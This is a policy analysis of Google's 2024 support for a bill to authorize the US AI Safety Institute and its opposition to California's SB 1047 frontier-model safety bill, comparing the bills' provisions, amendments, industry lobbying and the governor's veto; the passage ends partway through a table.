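# Google's 2024 support for a federal AI safety institute and its opposition to California's SB 1047

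## What did Google support in Congress in 2024?

In 2024 Google endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a US Senate bill that would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tests AI models. The same year, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed legal safety obligations on developers of the most powerful models. Neither bill became law.

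The debate over both bills was largely about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually define these by the computing power or money used to train them. A government concerned about these models can publish voluntary standards, which companies may ignore without legal penalty, or impose binding duties, which it enforces through penalties or lawsuits. In the United States, it also matters which government acts, because Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called preemption.

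### The institute and its legal footing

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. At Biden's direction, the Department of Commerce announced that it would set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate. AISI's staff worked on ways to measure AI safety, evaluated models, and wrote guidance on matters such as detecting AI-generated content. The department also assembled a consortium of outside organizations to help them, which by its own count had about 280 members after a year. Biden later made AISI the government's "primary" contact for companies that volunteered to submit frontier models for testing before or after release, as Axios noted in *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

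AISI was a small operation. NOTUS reported in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that it ran on $10 million Congress had provided in March 2024, because the executive order gave it no money.

An executive order is an instruction from a president to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that AISI might not last beyond the end of the year unless Congress acted.

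Donald Trump rescinded the order on returning to office in January 2025, but that did not by itself close the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had lobbied for the institute, wrote in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that when a president repeals an order, career staff generally expect to stop new work and wind down whatever the new administration's review finds disagreeable. No statute required the Commerce Department to keep the institute, so the department's leaders were free to shrink it or shut it down. By late February 2025, amid reports of cuts at NIST, Meyer thought the institute was effectively finished.

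AISI's supporters wanted Congress to authorize the institute, giving it a basis in law, because a president cannot abolish an authorized body without Congress. Authorization does not supply money, which Congress grants separately through appropriations. The Brookings paper *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* therefore urged Congress both to put the agency in statute and to fund it adequately. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS about the authorizing legislation: "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise."

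### What the Future of AI Innovation Act contained

Senators Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the bill (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, with one more cosponsor from each party. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) has two versions, the April text and a substitute that the Commerce Committee approved in July and Congress printed in December. Google expressed support once before the rewrite and once after it.

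The central provision in both versions is section 101, under which NIST would have established the institute. Its mission would have been to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Under the committee's text, staff would have assessed systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. They would have supported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and written security guidance for people who train models. They would also have worked on detecting and labeling synthetic content, and checked whether the metrics that industry and academics use to evaluate AI work.

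The committee's list of tasks is shorter than the one in the April text. It omits measurement research into model safety and guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI systems cause harm. The committee also replaced "safe" development of AI with "reliable and secure." The Center for Data Innovation, an early supporter, had singled out tracking incidents and sharing that data with allies as important in its *Letter in Support of the "The Future of AI Innovation Act"* (2024).

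Section 102 covered testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing. NIST and the Department of Energy would have run a testbed program using the computers and expertise of the national laboratories. Its priorities were security vulnerabilities, including autonomous cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This part of the bill came closest to the catastrophic risks that concerned California legislators. Vendors of foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) would have had "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them. The April version listed what the tests would involve, such as benchmarking models for accuracy and bias, and allowed officials to publish the findings. The committee removed that list and added a seven-year expiry date.

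Much of the rest had little to do with safety:

- **Prize competitions.** The April text would have required federal agencies to announce at least three competitions or similar investments, on problems ranging from microelectronics to detecting fentanyl at the border. The committee made the competitions optional.
- **Public datasets.** The White House science office would have chosen 20 datasets as priorities for federal investment, favoring data that private companies were unlikely to pay for.
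- **International cooperation.** Federal officials would have sought alliances with like-minded governments on technical standards. The committee barred China from these until the US Trade Representative found that it had met its World Trade Organization commitments.
- **Regulatory barriers.** The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would have reported on federal rules that impede AI innovation.

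The bill would not have required Google or any other developer to make its models safe, test them, publish a safety plan or hand over information. Both versions include clauses that deny NIST's director any new enforcement authority and bar reading the testbed section as a disclosure requirement. The committee also added language exempting material that a company deemed confidential from public-records requests, and only the company and AISI could have had access to what it gave the institute. Google gave up very little by supporting such a bill, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it wanted regulation, and better evidence that it wanted a permanent federal center of expertise on AI testing.

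Neither version of the Act contains a preemption clause, so California could still have enacted SB 1047 if the Act had passed. Only the committee's text mentions state governments, as possible partners of a nonprofit foundation that would support NIST's work.

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led H.R. 9497, which would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST to do similar voluntary work for six years. As introduced in September 2024, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

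This bill came closer to limiting state regulation, because it would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company gave NIST under the bill to regulate that company. A company could then have shared test results with NIST without worrying that a state regulator might later use them against it. The bill would not have preempted state law, since a state could still have passed its own law and gathered its own evidence.

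### What Google endorsed, and when

Google endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act on June 26, 2024, in a blog post by Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The post, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024), endorsed all five bills in the AI policy roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators had released in May. Young, the Act's Republican sponsor, belonged to that group. PYMNTS, in its report *AI Regulation*, identified the Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act as two of the five bills. Google endorsed the April text of the Act, which the committee had not yet rewritten.

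On July 29 more than 45 companies, trade associations and advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees. In *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, the Senate Commerce Committee presented the letter as a call to pass the Cantwell–Young bill, which it was due to consider two days later. The signatories had asked more generally that Congress authorize AISI, and they named no bill. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google and Anthropic did not. Several trade associations also signed, but a trade association's members do not necessarily share its position, so these signatures do not establish Google's.

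Google did sign a second letter, dated October 21, which the trade association SIIA (2024) published. It was addressed to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, and its other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, universities and AI safety groups. The signatories named S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 and urged the two chambers to agree on final legislation before the end of the year. They asked Congress to give the institute resources as well as a legal footing, so that it could work on research and "pre-deployment testing," which means testing models before release.

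Google backed the Senate bill on its own in June and did not sign the July letter. It joined its competitors only in October, when they asked for either bill or some combination of the two. At no point did all the leading AI companies jointly endorse the Senate bill specifically. Google's absence from the July letter probably means little, since Walker had endorsed the Act a month before.

 

### How the bill failed

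The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Act by voice vote on July 31, 2024. The main opponent was Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. According to MeriTalk, he called AISI "radical" and complained that White House officials and big technology companies would run it. Cruz offered an amendment to replace the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. The moratorium concerned federal policy, not state AI laws. *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (Axios, 2024) reported that no other senator supported the amendment.

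The committee accepted one Cruz amendment, which became section 304. It would have barred federal agencies from promoting any of 13 concepts in their AI policies, ranging from the idea that one race is superior to another to the idea that designers should build algorithms to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. The section was already in the Senate text when Google signed the October letter, but the letter asked the two chambers to settle on a final law, which hardly commits its signers to every clause.

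After the November election, the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense policy bill. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would move. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were also negotiating a wider AI package, but that effort failed. The final defense text, which lawmakers released in early December, did not authorize AISI. Axios found few AI provisions in the text, according to *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

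Axios attributed the outcome to a few Senate Republican holdouts, including Cruz, who kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Young maintained that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to his bill, which had no enforcement powers. But Cruz had argued in committee that Biden's order put NIST in charge of guiding the standards other agencies would use to regulate AI. Voluntary guidance can become rules in that way, even if nothing in the Act provided for it.

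Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on December 18, too late for a vote. Both it and H.R. 9497 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Cantwell and Young reintroduced the Act in February 2026, as Axios reported in *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. By then, the Commerce Department had renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

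## What did SB 1047 require, and what did Google say against it?

While Google was endorsing the Cantwell–Young bill in Washington, California legislators were considering a more demanding one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The state Senate approved it 32–1 in May. Wiener then amended it several times, most heavily in mid-August, and both houses passed the final version at the end of the month.

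### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models." Until 2027, a new model would have qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on additional data, would have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

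*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, put the bill's threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then available.

Most of the duties referred to "critical harm." The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a serious enough crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

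### What Google would have had to do

If Google had set out in 2026 to train a version of Gemini, its main family of models, that crossed both thresholds, it would have needed two safeguards in place before training started. The first was cybersecurity good enough to protect the model from theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers. The second was the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training run and every copy of the model under Google's control. When shutting the model down, Google would have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

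The bill's central document was a written safety and security protocol. Google would have had to describe how it planned to test whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Google would have had to publish it, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and other legally confidential material, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full text. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, already had a voluntary policy on such risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, which Anthropic cited in a letter about the bill.

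After training the model, Google would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would then have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. Google would have had to complete these steps before releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited both release and internal use.

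Google would have judged for itself whether the remaining risk was reasonable, without advance review by California, and the Attorney General could have challenged that judgment in court. Within 30 days of first releasing or using the model, Google would have filed a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Each year it would have filed another statement and hired an independent auditor. It would have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up.

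In carrying out these duties, Google would have had to consider guidance from NIST and from AISI, the institute it wanted Congress to authorize. The bill would not have required developers to follow that guidance, but it would have given the institute's voluntary work some legal weight in California.

SB 1047 would have barred Google from stopping or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It would also have applied to reports about dangerous models below the bill's thresholds, even if Google had broken no law. Google would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints as well.

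Google also sells cloud computing, and the bill had separate duties for operators of large computing clusters. Operators would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether those customers intended to do so, and be able to shut down the computing resources those customers used. A cluster counted if it could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that theoretical speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

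The Attorney General could have sued over any violation, but could have sought the largest civil penalties only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. If Google had spent $200 million on computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. The bill did not cap damages, so after a catastrophe they could easily have exceeded the penalties.

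### What the August amendments changed

Wiener made his last major changes to the bill in mid-August, as the Assembly Appropriations Committee endorsed it. A news report, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described the changes as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations.

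| Subject | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without harm or imminent danger | Possible only after harm or an imminent threat |
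| Testing | Developers specify tests before training | Developers describe a procedure before training and record specific tests before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | Developers send full copies to the division | Developers publish redacted copies, and the Attorney General can see the originals |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was a real concession. A developer that gives reasonable assurance is in effect vouching for an outcome, which is difficult when nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct. A company that had tested its model competently and acted on the results would have had a good defense even if a disaster followed.

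Anthropic had listed "broad pre-harm enforcement" among the provisions it wanted Wiener to remove or modify. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have fined Google for skipping its safety tests only if harm had occurred or danger was imminent. An injunction was still possible, but Calvin noted that under existing California law a court would grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury.

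The final version of SB 1047 would still have required developers to test their models and withhold unreasonably dangerous ones, and the Attorney General could still have sued them. A Tech Policy Press commentary therefore overstated how much the bill had been weakened when it complained that lobbying had effectively erased the enforcement mechanisms and turned requirements into suggestions. The audit rules even became stricter in one respect over the summer, as the start date for required audits moved from 2028 in the June version to 2026 in the final text.

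### Google's letter and the industry's objections

Google opposed SB 1047 in a letter to lawmakers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters story, quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment." The story appeared just before the Appropriations Committee vote, so Google was writing about a version from before the August 15 amendments.

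The story quotes only that fragment of the letter. It is a prediction about California's business climate and does not identify a provision Google wanted Wiener to delete or a change that would have won the company's support. The letter was lengthy, so Google presumably made more specific points. According to The Markup, Google wrote little in it about whistleblower protection and declined to comment on those provisions.

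Google's comparison with the rest of the world is doubtful when applied to the bill's scope. The Assembly committee noted that the European Union set a comparable threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so the EU's rules cover models that SB 1047 would not have covered. Google may have been referring to California's penalties and damages instead.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made more detailed objections. None of the opponents who gave an affiliation at the June 18 hearing spoke for Google, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The Chamber's arguments still help show which parts of the bill troubled industry and how far Wiener went to address its concerns.

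An early version of the bill exempted models that lacked hazardous capabilities, but developers had to claim the exemption before training. The Chamber called this a "catch-22," because a developer learns what a model can do by training it. The committee accepted the point and removed the exemption in June. This resolved the contradiction but subjected every covered model to the full set of duties. The August change to testing addressed more of the complaint by no longer requiring developers to name specific tests for a model that did not yet exist.

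The Chamber warned that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify. In response, the committee excluded modified versions outside the developer's control, and the final text limited the whole requirement to models the developer controlled. These changes helped Meta more than Google, whose most capable Gemini models are not available for download. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's representative, objected at the hearing that a shutdown could still take down harmless products built on the same model.

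Opponents had a stronger case on misuse by third parties. The Chamber argued that liability should fall on the person who intends harm, because no developer can foresee every use of a model. The August amendments clarified that developers would be responsible only for harms that their models caused or "materially enabled," but they would still have to plan for other people modifying their models.

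The committee's own analysis partly supported this concern. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior. Yet the original developer would have stayed responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the analysis expressed doubt that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold. The committee's remedy was to let the state adjust the threshold from 2027. The Chamber also objected to that, because it gave officials power over which models the law covered. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division did not resolve this objection, since the power passed to another agency.

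Opponents also warned of high compliance costs for startups. Wiener replied that the $100 million threshold kept small companies out. That is a good answer about direct costs, but a weaker one to the owner of a San Diego weather-forecasting company, who told the committee that small firms build on large models and would suffer if a developer had to withdraw one.

Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, another sponsoring organization, made a more general reply, telling the committee that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised "similar action" in Seoul a month earlier. Wiener argued that legislators could not rely on such promises, because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. A company that meant to keep its promises would have found much of the required testing familiar, but it would have been less used to a public official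 being able to sue it.

After the August amendments, Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, wrote that Google still disliked the bill, and a late August CalMatters story, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, listed the company among the opponents. It is less clear whether Google found the amendments inadequate or rejected the whole approach. The California Chamber of Commerce did reject the whole approach, telling legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

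KQED reported that Google also lobbied against AB 2930, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The original version would have outlawed discriminatory AI in sectors such as housing, insurance and health care. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. Because AB 2930 dealt with decisions about individual people, Google's lobbying against it is weak evidence of the company's views on frontier models. Google's opposition to two bills also doesn't establish that it opposed state AI laws in general.

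### The employees' letter and the veto

Some current or former employees of Google's AI lab disagreed with the company. On September 9, 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to support the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The total combines five companies and includes former employees, so it is weak evidence of how common this view was at DeepMind.

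Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly criticized the bill for singling out models by cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. It would also have applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions.

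The Chamber had also called the thresholds arbitrary, but Newsom's reasoning could lead to a law that covered more models, which industry had not requested. He wrote that California had a role and that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on empirical evidence. After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier models to advise the state, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

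## Were the two positions consistent?

Google's two positions in 2024 were consistent, but they are hard to interpret because the bills differed in two ways. The Future of AI Innovation Act was federal and voluntary, while SB 1047 was a state bill with binding duties. A company would have backed the Act and opposed SB 1047 if it wanted Congress to regulate frontier models instead of the states, or if it wanted no enforceable rules at all.

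| | Future of AI Innovation Act | SB 1047 (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have had duties | NIST and other federal agencies | Developers of models above the computing and cost thresholds, and operators of large computing clusters |
| Main duties | Set up AISI, write voluntary guidance, offer testing | Publish and follow a safety protocol, test models, withhold unreasonably dangerous ones, hire auditors, report incidents |
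| Penalties for companies | None | Injunctions, damages, and fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute (30 percent for later violations) |
| Cost to Google | Whatever it chose to spend on voluntary testing | Testing, audits, checks on cloud customers, exposure to lawsuits, and possibly a delayed or withheld model |

### The case for consistency

Google's letter against SB 1047 is a poor guide to why the company opposed the bill, and reporters differed over whose words they were quoting. The Markup attributed the warning about "least favorable jurisdictions" to Google, while a Reuters story carried by ThePrint attributed a very similar one to Meta. Both companies may have made the point.

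The blog post in which Walker endorsed the federal bills is more useful, because he also set out seven principles for regulating AI. He had state legislation in mind, since his opening mentions legislators "from Connecticut to California," though he did not name SB 1047. Two of the principles, on copyright and on supporting innovation, do little to distinguish the bills. The other five reduce to four premises that could lead a company to support the Act and oppose SB 1047.

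Walker wanted regulators to focus on what AI systems produce, "rather than trying to manage fast-evolving computer science and deep-learning techniques." The Act is compatible with this because it would have regulated neither research nor outputs. SB 1047 fits less well because it selected models by computing power and cost and imposed duties before training began. But it targeted real-world harm, and the August limits on fines brought it closer to the "intervention at points of actual harm" that Walker recommended. The remaining conflict was over the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Walker's premise is weakest here, because if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, regulators need to act before the harm occurs.

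He also wanted new laws only where existing ones left gaps. The Act would have filled no gap in companies' legal duties, because it imposed no duties on them. There was a stronger case that SB 1047 would fill one. In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that nothing prevented developers from misleading the public about their safety policies or test results. Opponents answered that existing law already punishes people who misuse AI, but that does not settle what a developer owes the public if it skips its own tests. If new laws should fill gaps, Google had some reason to support at least the disclosure parts of SB 1047.

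Walker proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which NIST would be the technical hub and existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, such as banking or transportation. The Act would have strengthened the hub without giving the sectoral agencies any new power over AI companies. SB 1047 conflicted less with this model after Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, although the final text still created a new board. The hub-and-spoke model is also difficult to apply to frontier AI. A banking regulator can supervise a bank's lending software, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone uses it, and Walker did not say which agency would be responsible for it before then.

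Walker's last premise was that regulation "should reflect truly national approaches," and he pointed to "more than 600 bills" in the states. The two bills differ most clearly on this point. But the 600 bills were only proposals, and the Act would not have overridden them or set a national safety rule in place of SB 1047. A preference for national rules was a good reason to oppose the California bill only if Congress was likely to pass such rules soon, or if no rule was better than California's. Walker praised Congress's work as "deliberate and balanced," but he did not describe a safety duty that he wanted Congress to impose on frontier developers.

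Google also did not describe one in *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, its list of requests to federal policymakers. The company asked for investment in research and infrastructure, worker training, wider adoption of AI and a "pro-innovation legal framework."

Walker's principles therefore make the two positions compatible, mostly because of the premise about national rules. But they may not explain why Google took those positions. Walker published them four months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, so Google could have written them to fit a view of the bill it already held.

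### The critics' case and the reply from Congress

Critics said more simply that Google backed a body that could not compel it to do anything and opposed a law that could. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that cosponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that the industry feared being held to the standards that apply to most other products. "Liability is alien to tech," Gandhi said. After the veto, Wiener said in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public," and blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" for the lack of binding rules.

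This account fits what Google did, but several California Democrats in Congress, as well as companies that would have had to comply with SB 1047, argued for federal rules. The Democrats' dispute with Wiener is the fullest version of the debate.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that SB 1047 relied on NIST guidance that did not yet exist. She overstated that reliance, since developers would have had to consider the guidance but not follow it. She also thought the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination and would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. She had not yet argued that states should leave the subject to Congress.

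Wiener nevertheless addressed that question four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that federal action on technology had been "limited at best" and that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data." It had not legislated on data privacy or net neutrality, and California had stepped in on both. On the missing standards, he noted that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. He thought a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

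Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the explicit argument for federal rules in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, after Wiener had amended the bill. Both representatives had defended California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions against federal preemption, so they did not object to state regulation in general. They thought frontier AI was different because only the federal government could negotiate international rules, and because the best protection against AI-assisted weapons was federal control of the physical tools needed to make them. They also argued that if California restricted an open-source model, someone could release it in another state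 and Californians could still download it.

Downloads do limit state power, but less than the two representatives suggested. As Wiener had told Lofgren, SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Few companies able to spend $100 million on training a model would want to give up that market.

Their argument also depended on Congress acting. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were "both moving" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for AISI, asked Pelosi and others who had sought the veto to turn the parts of SB 1047 they liked into federal law. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie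 put whistleblower protections first. By the end of the year Congress had not even authorized AISI, so Wiener's forecast was more accurate.

These members had some ties to Google or its industry. The Intercept's *Poll Shows Silicon Valley Rep. Zoe Lofgren At Odds With Her District* (2022) reported that Lofgren's daughter was a corporate counsel at Google and that Lofgren had received nearly $1 million in campaign contributions from tech-affiliated people and political action committees. Lofgren replied that her daughter did not hold an executive position. Pelosi disclosed that her husband had bought options on Alphabet shares in January 2025, after the debate had ended.

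This means that the members' agreement with Google is only limited evidence that the company's own reasons were disinterested. It doesn't show that the members were insincere, and their arguments should be judged on their merits.

### How opponents of SB 1047 used the federal institute

Trade associations connected the two campaigns by citing AISI's existence as a reason for California not to legislate. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce did so as early as March 26, 2024, three weeks before Cantwell and Young introduced their bill. In a letter published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the coalition told state senators it would make "far more sense" to let AISI finish its work before they considered safety protocols tied to its standards.

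After the legislature passed SB 1047, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association repeated the argument in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024). They told Newsom that leading AI companies were already working closely with AISI. They called this "a sensible way" to improve safety while the science of measuring it was still young, and said that federal coordination should remain "the backbone" of AI policy.

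A week later the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies also asked for a veto. They said AI safety was a global issue that needed federal solutions, but that they would support a California order or bill the following year, perhaps one building on AISI's standards. If they meant it, they opposed this bill at this time but accepted some role for the state.

The same organizations were active in Washington. TechNet, an association of technology executives, signed both of the Chamber's letters and endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act and its House counterpart. SIIA signed the March letter, asked for a veto of SB 1047 in August and published the October letter supporting AISI.

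These groups could use a federal institute to argue against SB 1047 whether or not Congress authorized it. The obvious weakness in their argument was that they were asking California to wait for a body that might soon be gone, and Wiener had cited the Republican platform as a reason to act. The Chamber answered that California could still legislate in 2025, whoever won the election.

None of the three letters names Google or lists the associations' member companies. The letters show how industry groups used AISI but don't explain why Google supported it. Google did join SIIA's October appeal, but only after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

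### What other supporters of the institute did

The other companies that signed the October letter are a better test of whether supporting AISI implied opposing SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) came closest to linking the two positions. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that risks such as biological weapons were national security matters, which federal agencies had the expertise to manage. He also argued that states competing for the same few experts would weaken the national effort. OpenAI accepted a role for states on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

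Kwon then wrote that Congress was considering bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and cited the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed, as an example, but the Act would not have regulated them. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to California enforcing safety protocols but hardly at all to their contents. OpenAI had, however, supported binding federal rules in the past. Wiener noted in his reply to Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended government licensing of powerful models, which would have gone further than SB 1047.

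Anthropic had a similar view of federal power but reached a different conclusion. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible when poor safety practices contributed to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe those practices. It also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division and the rules for cloud providers, and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

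Wiener made some of these changes and rejected others. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it said it was not certain. It expected that companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. It agreed that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California could draw on AISI's guidance when writing its own regulations, whereas the trade associations had presented the institute as a reason to wait.

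Meta focused on the bill's design. In its June letter to Wiener, described in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Meta had a particular interest in those obligations because its Llama models are open-source. A Meta policy manager said the company shared Wiener's goals but found SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix," according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Microsoft told KQED it had not taken a position on SB 1047, although The Markup reported that it had written to lawmakers about the bill.

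Supporting AISI did not commit a company to opposing state law, since Anthropic signed the October letter and had also given SB 1047 qualified approval. Google's opposition to the California bill was a separate decision and needs its own explanation.

Anthropic's example does not show what that explanation was. Google might have expected Congress to act sooner, or it might have faced higher costs. For instance, it runs a large cloud business, and the final bill kept the duties on cloud providers that Anthropic had wanted to remove. Google could also reasonably have worried more about lawsuits than Anthropic did.

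### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations fit Google's choices in 2024. Google may have wanted Congress to regulate frontier models instead of the states, it may have opposed binding duties from any government, or it may have objected mainly to the design of SB 1047. These explanations suggest different responses from Google to federal proposals with binding duties and state proposals with light ones.

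| Explanation | Binding federal bill | Light state law | Moratorium on state laws with no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google wanted federal regulation | Support | Oppose, or ask Congress to replace it | Ask for a federal rule as well |
| Google opposed binding duties | Oppose or try to weaken | Oppose, unless it heads off a stricter law | Support |
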